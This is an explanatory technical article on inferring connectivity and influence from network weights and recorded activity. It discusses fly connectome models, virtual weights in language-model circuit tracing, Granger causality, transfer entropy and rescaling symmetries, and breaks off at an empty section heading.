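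The wiring from the odour-coding cells to the output neurons gave a less stable result. When Liu tuned each version separately, the real wiring was 0.09 more accurate than a shuffle of the odour cells' identities. When Liu allowed only properties consistent with measurements from real flies, the real wiring was 0.09 less accurate. The connections stayed the same, but the outcome depended on which odour cells were active, because the pattern of activity determined which connections the model used. When one subtype made up less than about 18% of the active cells, the real wiring never did clearly worse than the shuffle, and above that share it never did clearly better. Brain imaging suggests a share of about 44%, at which the model with the real wiring could not learn at all. Liu concludes that the model is inadequate there, not that the fly's wiring is bad.

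In a model with no such properties to adjust, the exact wiring has clearer effects. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) describes a network built from the wiring of a whole fly larva, with nothing fitted to data. Random networks with the same weights and the same numbers of connections per neuron amplified signals about as much and were also nearly linear, but the exact wiring determined where an input travelled and which neurons dominated the strongest patterns of activity. W should be a good guide to influence in such a case, because slopes barely change in a nearly linear network.

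### Large weights that do nothing

Even the exact weights of a language model can suggest connections that play no part in what the model does. This problem appears when researchers describe a model through recognisable concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) trained an additional network to reproduce the outputs of a language model's MLP layers, which process each position separately. The added network's units, called features, are mostly inactive, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a number that ends in 6.

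Every layer of the language model adds its output to a shared list of activations called the residual stream. Each feature reads one pattern from this stream and writes others to it. The overlap between what feature s writes and what feature t reads is the "virtual weight" from s to t. If a_s is the activation of s, then

direct contribution of s to the pre-activation of t = a_s × virtual weight

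The virtual weight describes one route from feature s to feature t and is the same for every text. Feature s can also affect t through other features or through attention, which depends on the text.

Millions of features share a stream with far fewer dimensions, so their patterns overlap. As a result, two features that are never active together on real text can have a large virtual weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the features at the other end had no clear connection to games.

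These weights are accurate. If someone artificially switched on the first feature while the second was active, the second would respond as the weight implies. But the two features are never active together on the inputs the model ordinarily receives.

To find the connections that matter in practice, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

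adjusted weight = virtual weight × (average of a_s a_t) ÷ (average of a_t)

For example, a virtual weight of 3 between features that are never active together becomes 0. A virtual weight of 0.2 becomes 0.4 if s has an activation of 2 whenever t is active. After this adjustment, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense. But some extremely small virtual weights rose to the top of the list, so the ranking depends heavily on the activity statistics as well as on the weights. The adjustment also handles inhibition poorly, because a feature that suppresses another is rarely active at the same time.

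The raw weights were a good guide without any adjustment when all the features studied were regularly active on the same kind of input. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers between 0 and 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining virtual weights were easy to interpret. Features that respond to individual numbers feed into features that respond to a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and these promote answers that end in 5.

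A follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), measured how often large weights are misleading. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, then rewrote it as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They estimated how much each weight changes the model's predictions, which they call its effectiveness. For samples of the weights, they also measured whether removing each one makes the predictions worse or better on average.

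Helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, but it has little effect because other routes override it. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promote characters that belong in Chinese text, and removing them would make the model's predictions worse.

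A third feature shows how cancellation can make weights misleading. The feature responds to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from signals for position in the text. These signals reach it directly, and a second set of position signals reaches it through attention. The two sets add up to a nearly constant value, so position has little effect on when the feature is active.

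A weight's effectiveness was a much better guide than its size to whether the model could do without it. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the average prediction error by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. For comparison, the training loss ended at about 3.33 nats. Many connections still matter, however. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 99% of the total benefit from helpful weights would require 13.6% of all the virtual weights, or about 45 million.

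## What do estimates made from recorded activity measure?

Neuroscientists usually have to infer connections from recorded activity. Researchers can apply the same methods to a trained network's activations. More data reduces random error but does not change the quantity a method measures. That quantity is what the method would return from an unlimited recording, and in one simple case it is the weight matrix.

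### When regression recovers the weights

Suppose a linear network receives noise, a fresh random number for each unit at each step:

h(t+1) = W h(t) + ε(t+1)

Let S(τ) be the matrix of lagged covariances. Its entry in row i and column j is the average of h_i(t+τ) h_j(t), after subtracting each unit's mean. If we multiply both sides of the equation by the activations at time t and average, the noise term drops out, because noise that arrives at t+1 is unrelated to earlier activity. This leaves

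S(1) = W S(0), and therefore W = S(1) S(0)⁻¹

Lagged regression predicts each unit's next activation from a weighted sum of all units' current activations, using the coefficients that minimize squared error. With unlimited data, those coefficients equal the network's weights. Novelli, Atay and colleagues (2019) give the same identity in *Deriving pairwise transfer entropy from network structure and motifs* and note that it can be used to reconstruct the weights directly from observations.

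The inverse of S(0) corrects for correlations among the senders. In the four-unit network from the first section, unit 1 drives units 2 and 3 with weights of 0.8, and unit 2 drives unit 4 with a weight of 0.5. Suppose unit 1 has a variance of 1 and units 2 and 3 each receive independent noise with a variance of 0.36, which makes their correlation 0.64 instead of 1. A regression of unit 4 on unit 3 alone gives a coefficient of 0.32, although the weight from unit 3 to unit 4 is zero. A regression on all four units gives 0.5 for unit 2 and 0 for unit 3.

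This result requires a linear network, a recording of every unit that matters, noise that is independent from one step to the next, and enough independent variation among the units for S(0) to have an inverse. If the units have a nonlinear activation function and their activations are jointly Gaussian, the coefficient from j to i is W_ij times the average slope of unit i, provided that any other input is independent of the current activations. For example, a weight of 1 into a unit with an average slope of 0.4 would have a coefficient of 0.4. Regression then returns the average one-step Jacobian, which would be counted as an error on a benchmark scored against the weights. This is only an approximation for tanh units, because their activations are bounded and so never exactly Gaussian.

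### Granger causality and transfer entropy

Granger causality compares two regressions. The first predicts unit i from its own past, and the second adds the past of unit j. Schwarze, Ichinaga and Brunton (2022), in *Network inference via process motifs for lagged correlation in linear stochastic processes*, describe the usual linear measure, which for a single pair of units is

Granger causality from j to i = ln ( error variance without j ÷ error variance with j )

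Transfer entropy replaces the regressions with probabilities. For one step of history, it is

transfer entropy from j to i = average of log₂ [ p(h_i(t+1) | h_i(t), h_j(t)) ÷ p(h_i(t+1) | h_i(t)) ]

The numerator is the probability of unit i's next value given both units' present values, and the denominator is the same probability given only unit i's present value. As Friston and colleagues note, transfer entropy is zero if and only if the source's past is irrelevant to the target once the target's own past is known. It can therefore detect dependence that a linear regression misses. For example, if y(t+1) is the square of x(t) plus noise, and x is distributed symmetrically around zero, the linear coefficient is zero but the transfer entropy is not.

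*Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009) proves that, for Gaussian activity, Granger causality is twice transfer entropy when both use natural logarithms. In bits, transfer entropy is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of error variances used in Granger causality. The equivalence, restated in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010), also holds when both measures condition on other units.

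Neither measure is an estimate of a weight, even in a linear network with unlimited data. Suppose y(t+1) = w x(t) + noise, where x takes a new, independent Gaussian value at every step. Without x, the error variance is w² var(x) + var(noise). With x, it is var(noise), so

transfer entropy from x to y = ½ log₂ ( 1 + w² var(x) ÷ var(noise) )

| Weight | Standard deviation of x | Standard deviation of noise | Transfer entropy (bits) | Effect on y of adding 0.1 to x |
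|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1.16 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.33 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

In the third row, the weight is halved but transfer entropy more than doubles, because x varies more. In the last row, x never changes, so it cannot help predict y, although y would respond if x did change. Transfer entropy also has no sign. These properties are acceptable when measuring how much of y's variation x accounts for in ordinary operation, but not when measuring how far y would move if x changed.

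The surrounding network affects both variances in this formula. Novelli and colleagues calculated this effect for linear networks with Gaussian noise. When the weights are small, the transfer entropy across a link is roughly proportional to the square of its weight, with higher-order terms that depend on the other connections. Extra inputs to the source make it vary more, which raises the transfer entropy, while extra inputs to the target act like noise and lower it. They simulated 10,000 networks of 100 nodes, giving every link a weight of 0.1, and calculated the transfer entropy between linked nodes. The average transfer entropy still differed by up to a factor of three between pairs with different numbers of inputs.

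Links from well-connected nodes to poorly connected ones should therefore be easier to detect than links in the opposite direction. Novelli and colleagues also found that, when weights are positive, transfer entropy is higher in tightly clustered networks, where the source and target often share a driver or have a second path between them. Estimates from simulated recordings of 100,000 steps matched the theory, so these differences are not sampling error. Networks of on-off units with random rules also showed the effect of the number of inputs but not that of clustering, so the clustering effect may depend on linearity.

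Correlation between the source and the target's past lowers both measures. If this correlation is ρ, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the source's variance is new information, and var(x) in the formula shrinks by that factor. With a weight of 1, unit variances and a correlation of 0.95, the transfer entropy is 0.07 bits instead of 0.50. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) derives a reduction of this kind for both measures. In a strongly coupled network, an influential source may therefore score low because its activity is redundant with the target's past.

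### What to hold constant at longer lags

A pairwise estimate uses only the source and the target, while a fully conditioned estimate also includes every other recorded unit. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) compares them mathematically for linear networks with Gaussian noise. Pairwise transfer entropy identified the right links when the connections formed a simple chain or loop, but it produced many false links when they branched like a tree. Conditioning on the appropriate other units removed the false links.

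Units can be correlated without affecting each other. Schwarze and colleagues express the covariance between two nodes in a linear network as a sum over pairs of walks that start at the same node, with one walk ending at each of the two. The more such pairs there are, the more one node's activity reveals about the other's.

At lags above one, conditioning can also remove real influence from the estimate. Suppose the earlier three-unit chain, with weights of 2.0 from A to B and 1.5 from B to C, is linear and every unit receives independent noise with variance 1. A regression of C at time t+2 on A at time t gives a coefficient of 3.0, the product of the two weights, and the transfer entropy at that lag is 0.96 bits. If the regression also includes B at time t+1, the coefficient of A falls to zero, because B's activation carries all of A's influence on C.

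Both answers are correct. The first is the total influence of A on C at lag two, and the second is the direct influence. What matters is the time at which one holds the other units constant:

| Predictors of unit i at time t+τ | Coefficient of unit j at time t, for τ above one |
|---|---|
| Unit j at time t | The influence of j, mixed with that of every unit correlated with j |
| All units at time t | Total lagged influence, the entry of W to the power τ |
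| All units at time t and at every step in between | Direct influence, which is zero |

The second row follows from S(τ) = W^τ S(0), which has the same form as the one-step identity. The chain suits the pairwise estimate because A's activity is unrelated to that of B and C at the same moment. In a network with feedback, the pairwise coefficient generally equals neither the total nor the direct influence. A Granger analysis that includes several past steps of every unit corresponds to the third row. In a simple recurrent network, its coefficients beyond lag one should be close to zero, however long influence lasts.

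Full conditioning takes more computation and data than plain lagged correlation, so Schwarze and colleagues looked for a method between the two. They subtracted an estimate of the confounding, or of influence running in the opposite direction, from each pair's lagged correlation. On simulated linear data in which activity changes slowly, this was at least as accurate as Granger causality and transfer entropy and much faster. However, they gave every method the number of links in the network, and they tested only whether it detected each link, not how well it estimated the link's strength.

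### Networks without noise

The calculations so far depend on noise, and most trained networks have none when they run. Their starting state and inputs determine every later activation, so a model with the right form predicts the target perfectly, with zero error variance. The ratio in the Granger and transfer entropy formulas is then infinite if the source improves the prediction, or zero divided by zero if the other predictors already determine the target.

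An analysis of such a network can still produce finite numbers, but they come from rounding, from sorting activations into bins, or from a model that cannot reproduce the activation function. Adding noise to the network while it runs makes the measures well defined, but their values then depend on the amount of noise. In the earlier table, reducing the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.1 raised the transfer entropy from 0.50 to 3.33 bits, although the weight stayed the same.

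Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, studied a deterministic cellular automaton whose connections and rules are all known. It is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its own present value and those of its two neighbours. Transfer entropy stays finite because there are only two possible values. Under the rule they used, most of the row settles into a repeating background, and patterns called gliders travel across it.

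They compared transfer entropy with information flow, a measure that uses the distribution of a cell's next value when someone *sets* the source cell and the other inputs instead of observing them. The table gives averages for a cell's influence on its right-hand neighbour one step later.

| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, given 16 past steps of the target | 0.080 |
| The same, also given the target's other neighbour | 0.193 |
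| Information flow | 0.523 |
| Transfer entropy, given one past step of the target and its other neighbour | 0.521 |

Transfer entropy and information flow disagreed mostly in the background, where each cell repeats a short cycle. A cell's own past predicts it almost perfectly there, so the source adds almost no information, and transfer entropy was high only in the gliders. Information flow was about as high in the background as in the gliders, since changing the source would still change the target. A trained network that has settled into a repeating cycle would likewise have strong influence between units but a transfer entropy near zero.

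Transfer entropy also suggested influence where there was none. No cell can affect another cell two places away in a single step, yet transfer entropy at that distance looked much like transfer entropy between neighbours. Information flow was correctly zero at that distance, and so was transfer entropy conditioned on all the true inputs.

Lizier and Prokopenko conclude that the two measures serve different purposes. They recommend using information flow first, to establish which cells affect which, and then transfer entropy, to describe how the system processes information. As the last row of the table shows, prediction can substitute for intervention only if one conditions on exactly the inputs that determine the target, and on no more of the target's past than those inputs include. In a simple recurrent network, those inputs are the state of all the units one step earlier and the current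 input. But identifying the correct inputs is much of the problem. Lizier and Prokopenko also warn that the substitution fails if important combinations of inputs never occur in the recording.

### Duplicate units and shared inputs

The activity of a trained network often varies in far fewer independent ways than the network has units. In the extreme case, two units always hold the same value. If the true weights from them to a third unit are 0.5 and 0, coefficients of 0.25 and 0.25, or of 3 and −2.5, fit the recording equally well because they have the same sum. A method that penalises large coefficients would return the even split, and one that penalises the number of connections might assign all the weight to the wrong unit.

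The same ambiguity affects larger groups. If 100 units vary in only five independent directions, the recording determines five combinations of the 100 weights into each unit and leaves the other 95 undetermined. S(0) then has no inverse, and a longer recording of the same kind of activity does not determine the rest. If two senders are only near-duplicates, the estimates of their weights still converge if the model is right, but estimation needs more data. At a correlation of 0.99, it needs about 50 times as much as for uncorrelated senders to reach the same precision.

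Shared inputs can also make unconnected units appear connected. Suppose two units have no connection between them and each copies the same input, whose successive values are correlated at 0.9. The activation of one unit then predicts the next activation of the other with a coefficient of 0.9. Inputs to a language model are also correlated over time, because each word makes some later words more likely. A researcher studying a trained network can record the input and add it to the regression, which removes the false link if the regression model is otherwise correct. A neuroscientist cannot do this for inputs from cells that nobody recorded.

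Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, studied how such inputs affect models that explain each neuron's activity by the stimulus and the activity of other neurons. Using simulations and recordings from the visual cortex, auditory cortex and hippocampus, they found that common methods typically overestimate the coupling between neurons and underestimate the effect of the stimulus. The models' ambiguity pushed estimates consistently in one direction, so repeating the analysis would make them look more reliable than they are.

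Neither adding hidden variables for the unrecorded cells nor favoring sparse solutions removed the error by itself. Estimates became accurate when Sachdeva and colleagues first correctly identified which connections and stimulus effects were zero, then estimated the rest. This method relies on many of them being zero, so it would not help much in a fully connected recurrent layer, where almost every weight is nonzero.

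### False links with unlimited data

In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, Das and Fiete (2020) report that even recording every cell for an unlimited time would not be enough to infer such a network's connections correctly. They simulated neurons arranged in a ring, each with the same pattern of weights to the others. The pattern was shaped like the cross-section of a Mexican hat, with a peak in the middle and a dip on either side. They multiplied all the recurrent weights by a single number, r, so that they could strengthen the coupling without changing which neurons were connected.

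Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) describes a network in three regimes. With weak weights, the network behaves like a sensory circuit. With medium weights, it amplifies its input, and with strong weights, it can hold a memory. In the strong regime, the network formed patterns of activity that made unconnected neurons highly correlated, and a wide range of inference methods mistakenly identified links between them.

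Good inference methods are supposed to "explain away" such correlations, as the regression on all four units did for units 3 and 4. Das and Fiete found that this fails when the model used for inference differs from the true dynamics. They consider such a mismatch inevitable with real data. To see why the failure gets worse as correlations rise, suppose unit 2 drives a target with weight 0.5 and unit 3 does not. Both units have variance 1, and the recording of unit 2 contains measurement error with variance 0.1 that the model ignores.

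| Correlation between units 2 and 3 | Estimated link from unit 2 (true value 0.5) | Estimated link from unit 3 (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

These are the values for unlimited data. The error in the model is the same in both rows, but at the higher correlation unit 3 tracks unit 2's activity nearly as well as the faulty recording does, so the regression splits the weight between unit 3 and the recording.

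Activations read from a trained network contain no measurement error of this kind. Other mismatches can still occur, such as fitting a straight line to a curved activation function or leaving out a network's gates. A model with exactly the right form would avoid them. Strong correlations between units would then only increase the amount of data needed, provided no unit's activity was fully redundant. More flexible models may also reduce the mismatch. *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (2025) trained a neural network to predict spikes while learning the connections separately. On simulated ring networks, the method recovered the weights more accurately than standard methods and produced fewer false links.

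Das and Fiete proposed changing the data instead. They suppressed the circuit's activity with a simple drive that pushed it far from its usual states, then used the activity recorded shortly afterwards. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) notes that this does not require controlling and tracking each neuron separately. With enough such data, Das and Fiete expect even a simple correlation method to outperform sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity. The 2019 preprint of their study, *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, also suggests injecting strong noise. Both approaches plausibly help because they disrupt the correlations in the circuit's undisturbed activity.

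One could easily start a trained network from thousands of random states with independent activations, run it for one step from each, and fit a regression. This would largely solve the problem of duplicate units. But, like the averaged Jacobian of the simulated zebrafish circuit, the result would describe states that the network might never visit, so data that help recover the weights can still give a worse estimate of influence.

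### Connections from fast fluctuations

A more optimistic result comes from Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*. They showed that correlations between two neurons can reveal the direct connections between them, even without a recording of the whole network or a detailed model of the cells. At high frequencies, for two different neurons i and j,

S_ij ≈ V_ij S_jj + S_ii V_ji*

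S_ij is now the correlation between the two neurons' activity at one frequency, and S_ii and S_jj describe the fluctuations of each neuron on its own. V_ij, the effective connection from j to i, is the synaptic weight multiplied by the synapse's filter (how it spreads a signal over time) and by the receiving cell's gain. The asterisk marks a complex conjugate, which reverses time. Because signals take time to arrive, the effect of j on i and the effect of i on j appear on opposite sides of zero delay and can be separated.

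The method works because synapses and cells smooth out fast fluctuations. In a common model of a spiking neuron, the strength of an effective connection is inversely proportional to frequency to the power 1.5. At ten times the frequency, a direct connection is about 32 times weaker, but a path through one intermediate cell is 1,000 times weaker because it smooths the signal twice. At high enough frequencies, almost only the direct connections remain. Correlated input from outside the network also fades, for the same reason.

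Wakhloo and Mizera tested this on a simulated network of 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons. They estimated the effective connections from 5.6 hours of simulated activity in only 200 of the cells, then compared the estimates with the true values. The correlation was 0.86 for excitatory connections and 0.99 for inhibitory ones, which were about four times as strong on average. The true values were the effective connections over the first 10 milliseconds, which include the receiving cell's gain, not the bare synaptic weights.

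This does not contradict Das and Fiete, because the proof applies to a different kind of network. It assumes many neurons in a steady, asynchronous state with mostly random connections. It excludes networks whose activity follows a few strong collective patterns, as in the ring with strong weights. Wakhloo and Mizera speculate, but have not shown, that the method would still work if such patterns changed slowly enough.

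Trained recurrent networks often have the kind of collective activity that the proof excludes. Simple recurrent networks also lack the smoothing. When a unit passes its signal on in one step, a signal that alternates at every step is transmitted as strongly as a slow one, so direct connections don't stand out more at high frequencies than at low ones. A GRU unit with a constant update gate of 0.1 does smooth its input. It passes on only about 5% of a signal that alternates at every step, and two such units in a row pass on about 0.3%. But a GRU's gates usually change with the input, so the amount of smoothing changes too.

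## Why does scoring estimates against the weights mislead?

Researchers can test the methods in the previous section on a trained network because they know its weights exactly. They record the network's activations, estimate its connections, and score the estimates against the weights, which serve as the ground truth, or reference answer. But influence often differs from the weights, so a method that measures influence correctly can get a poor score.

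### Eight pairs of units

Suppose a benchmark covers eight ordered pairs of units from a larger network, and the question is which senders affect which receivers within two steps.

| Number of pairs | Weight | What happens in the data | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | The receiver responds normally | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | The receiver is saturated throughout | Practically none |
| 2 | No | Signals pass through a third unit | Yes |
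| 2 | No | No path leads from sender to receiver | None |

Benchmarks often report precision, the share of a method's reported links that are in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's links that the method reports. An estimator that detects influence perfectly reports four links here, in the first and third rows. Only two of these pairs have a weight, out of four weights in total, so its precision and recall are both 50%. Picking four of the eight pairs at random would give the same scores on average. An estimator that copies the weight matrix scores 100% on both measures but is wrong about influence in half the pairs.

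Counting only influence after one step would remove the two indirect links. The perfect estimator's precision would then rise to 100%, but its recall would stay at 50% because of the saturated receivers.

Recording for longer would not help if those units stayed saturated. The same problem occurs in brains. Laasch, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity*, point out that a physical connection can be so weak in some states that an estimate from recordings of those states would miss it.

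The exercise is invented, but large mismatches do occur. Fakhar, Hadaeghi and Hilgetag (2022), in *Causal Influences Decouple From Their Underlying Network Structure In Echo State Networks*, studied recurrent networks whose hidden weights keep their initial values while training adjusts only the readout. They disabled nodes to measure influence, and found that the wiring determined the influence between nodes in a poorly tuned network but had little bearing on it in a well-tuned one. If this holds more widely, the weights are the least reliable reference for the networks that perform best. However, disabling a node is a large perturbation whose effects can spread along many paths, so saturation may not explain the whole mismatch.

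### Changing the weights without changing the behaviour

Even when two units have a direct and working connection, the size of the weight can be partly arbitrary. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so some changes to a ReLU network's weights don't change what the network does.

Take a network that follows h(t+1) = φ(W h(t) + U x(t+1) + b) and produces the output V h(t), where V is the readout matrix. Choose a positive factor c_i for each unit, and let C be the matrix with these factors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then make four replacements:

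W → C W C⁻¹, U → C U, b → C b, V → V C⁻¹

If the starting state is also multiplied by C, the next state becomes

φ(C W C⁻¹ C h + C U x + C b) = φ(C (W h + U x + b)) = C φ(W h + U x + b)

Every unit now holds c_i times its old activation at every step. The new readout divides by the same factor, so the network gives exactly the same output for every input. The weight from unit j to unit i, however, has become

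new W_ij = (c_i ÷ c_j) × W_ij

In *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, Neyshabur, Wu and colleagues (2016) proved this for recurrent networks with several layers and showed that every rescaling of individual units that leaves such a network unchanged has this form. A unit must keep the same factor at every step because the network reuses its weights. They wanted a training method that treats equivalent networks alike. Ordinary gradient descent does not, so the size of a trained weight can partly reflect the scale at which training began.

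Rescaling can make any one nonzero weight between two different units arbitrarily large or small in magnitude. It cannot change a weight's sign, make a zero weight nonzero, or alter the weight from a unit to itself. It also preserves the product of the weights around any closed loop, because the scaling factors cancel.

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that exact rescaling fails for tanh and sigmoid, so it also fails for the units of a standard GRU or LSTM. Rescaling can still work approximately when tanh activations stay near zero. If a unit's activation is 0.1, halving its pre-activation halves the activation with an error of about 0.25%. A tanh network also has an exact sign symmetry, because reversing the sign of a unit's activation and of all the weights into and out of it, except its weight onto itself, leaves the output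 unchanged. The sign of a connection between two such units is therefore partly a convention.

Related symmetries exist in newer designs. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists them for attention and for normalisation layers, which rescale activations. In an attention head, for example, multiplying the value matrix W_V by 10 and dividing the output matrix W_O by 10 changes the individual weights but not the product W_O W_V. In Mamba, doubling a mode's write coefficients and halving its read coefficients doubles the stored value but leaves the output unchanged.

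### Measuring influence on a common scale

Granger causality and transfer entropy do not change when a ReLU network is rescaled, provided that any noise entering a unit is rescaled with it. If a source's activations become ten times larger, its regression coefficient becomes ten times smaller and the predictions stay the same. If the target's activations become ten times larger, both error variances become 100 times larger and their ratio stays the same. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* explains that transfer entropy is also unchanged by any invertible transformation of the predicted variable, even a nonlinear one.

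Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore have very different weights but the same transfer entropies. A measure that takes the same values in both networks cannot, in general, track the size of their weights. A benchmark that scores estimates against the weights would give the same estimates different scores in the two networks.

The raw Jacobian has the same problem as the weights. The slope of a ReLU unit depends only on whether its pre-activation is positive, which rescaling does not change, so the one-step Jacobian J becomes C J C⁻¹. The inner factors cancel in the product of Jacobians over several steps. Rescaling therefore multiplies the influence of j on i by c_i/c_j at every lag, just as it does the weight.

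The standard deviations of the activations provide a correction. Rescaling multiplies the standard deviation of unit i, σ_i, by c_i. We can therefore define

standardised influence of j on i = raw influence × (σ_j ÷ σ_i)

The source's standard deviation is in the numerator and the target's is in the denominator, so the factors cancel. A value of 0.5 means that raising the source by one standard deviation would raise the target by half of its own standard deviation, if the effect stayed proportional. The table shows three versions of the same ReLU network at a moment when unit B is active. Unit B also receives other inputs.

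| Version | Weight from A to B | Standard deviation of A | Standard deviation of B | Raw influence | Standardised influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A scaled by 0.1 | 5 | 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B scaled by 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

In the simplest case, transfer entropy follows standardised influence exactly. If a source takes new, independent Gaussian values at every step and the target is a weighted copy plus independent Gaussian noise, then

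transfer entropy = −½ log₂(1 − s²)

where s is the standardised influence. In the previous section's example, where transfer entropy rose from 0.50 to 1.16 bits although the weight had halved, the standardised influence also rose, from 0.71 to 0.89. This exact relation breaks down when the source is correlated with other units or with the target's past, but standardised influence is still a fairer reference for the size of such estimates.

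Standardised influence also has weaknesses. Like transfer entropy, it is zero for a source that never varies, and it is undefined for a target that never varies. Dividing by a very small standard deviation can also make a negligible effect look important. Suppose a saturated unit has a slope of 0.01 and its activation has a standard deviation of only 0.002. A source with a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a raw influence of 0.01 but a standardised influence of 0.5. The source accounts for much of the target's variation, but the target barely varies. Reporting the raw influence and both standard deviations alongside the standardised value would reveal this.

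Scoring only whether a connection exists avoids the question of scale in a sparse network, because rescaling never creates or removes a zero. In a fully connected layer, almost every weight is nonzero, so practically every link a method reports counts as correct. The benchmark then needs a threshold for which weights are large enough to count, which makes the score depend on scale again. With a threshold of 1, the connection from A to B in the table would be absent from the original network but present in the second version, although the two networks behave identically.

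### Benchmarks that look for the wiring

The weights are still a reasonable reference for researchers who want to recover the wiring. Das and Fiete, for instance, set out to infer connections, so they were right to compare their estimates with the true ones. Three more recent studies also score estimates against known connections, and their results are useful as long as one reads them as measures of how well the estimates recover the wiring.

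Laasch and colleagues simulated networks of 10, 100 and 250 nodes. In most of their tests, each node was a noisy oscillator representing a small patch of brain tissue, and signals took up to 10 milliseconds to travel between nodes. They scored each method by the correlation between its estimated matrix and the true coupling matrix. One method, lagged correlation, finds the delay at which two signals match best, then uses that delay to choose the connection's direction and the signals' correlation as its strength. Another method combines the signals' covariance with the covariance between the signals and their rates of change, which makes it close to a continuous-time version of the lagged regression in the previous section.

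The best method for recovering a network's wiring depends on the network's dynamics as well as on the wiring itself. In an example with ten oscillators and few connections, lagged correlation scored 0.97 and the derivative-based method scored 0.52. In linear networks without delays, the derivative-based method did better. It was nearly perfect because its assumptions matched the network, while lagged correlation had no delays from which to infer direction. In the oscillator networks, lagged correlation also got worse rapidly once nodes had more than about five inputs each.

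The title of Laasch and colleagues' paper refers to effective connectivity, which they define as the structure together with a model of how each node behaves. They describe recovering the wiring as their first step, and the coupling matrix is the right reference for that step. They then put the estimated connections back into the oscillator model and compared the resulting activity with the original. In the ten-node example, the average correlation was 0.91 with the connections from lagged correlation and 0.80 with those from the derivative-based method.

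This second test comes closer to measuring influence, but the simulations received exactly the same random noise as the original network. With different noise, the advantage of lagged correlation disappeared. Shared noise can also produce a good match when the connections contribute nothing. One node received no input from the others, so its activity came entirely from its own oscillation and noise. Lagged correlation correctly gave it no incoming connections and reproduced its activity perfectly, while the derivative-based method still reached 0.94. Perturbing one node at a time would have tested influence more directly.

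They also applied lagged correlation to recordings of eight motor neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Of the 25 links it reported, 21 were in the wiring diagram. An earlier method had found 14 correct links, also with four false ones. This is evidence only about wiring, because Randi and colleagues found that in many directly wired pairs of the worm's neurons, stimulating one produced no response in the other.

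### Counting influence as an error

Simeon (2026), in *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, also tried to recover W, but from sessions that each recorded only some of the units. The test networks were small, untrained and had no negative weights. Simeon pooled the covariances from all sessions, applied lagged regression, and then removed connections that broke certain rules, such as the rule that a unit cannot connect to itself. With 30 units, 1,000 time steps and about two thirds of the units recorded per session, the typical error per weight was 0.053, compared with 0.561 for chance. In the baseline set-up, the estimated weights correlated with the true weights at 0.90.

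These are good results for the stated aim. Simeon's analysis of the remaining error, however, shows how much the choice of reference matters. The networks follow

x(t+1) = W φ(x(t)) + b(t)

where b(t) is the input. As in Cessac and Sepulchre's model, the slope that matters is the sender's, so the average one-step influence of j on i is W_ij times the average slope of unit j. If the states are Gaussian and the input is independent of them, regression with unlimited data returns exactly this product. Simeon subtracts W from it and calls the difference "model mismatch".

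If the state of unit j were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.8, roughly the value in Simeon's tanh networks, the average slope of tanh would be about 0.69. A weight of 1 would then produce an estimate of 0.69, which equals the average influence but would be scored as 0.31 too low against the weight.

Changing the reference would not have removed most of the error in these experiments, because part of each network's drive depended on its current state. This dependence violated the assumption of independent input and produced an error 3.5 times as large as the model mismatch. That error would also be a problem for anyone estimating influence.

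Simeon tried to correct for the slopes by giving a second estimator the true activation function and input statistics, but its errors were larger at every level of stimulation, by a factor of 5.2 at a moderate level and 10.3 at the highest. According to Simeon, this is because the correction can make the matrix inversion less stable. Someone who wants average influence has no reason to make this correction, because the simpler regression already estimates that quantity.

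The experiments also relate to the earlier point that data that help recover the weights can worsen estimates of influence. When Simeon recorded every unit without random stimulation, the error exceeded 4, because the network's own activity did not vary in enough independent ways. Moderate stimulation reduced the error to about 0.03, but stimulation also moves the units away from their usual states.

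### The same method in different regimes

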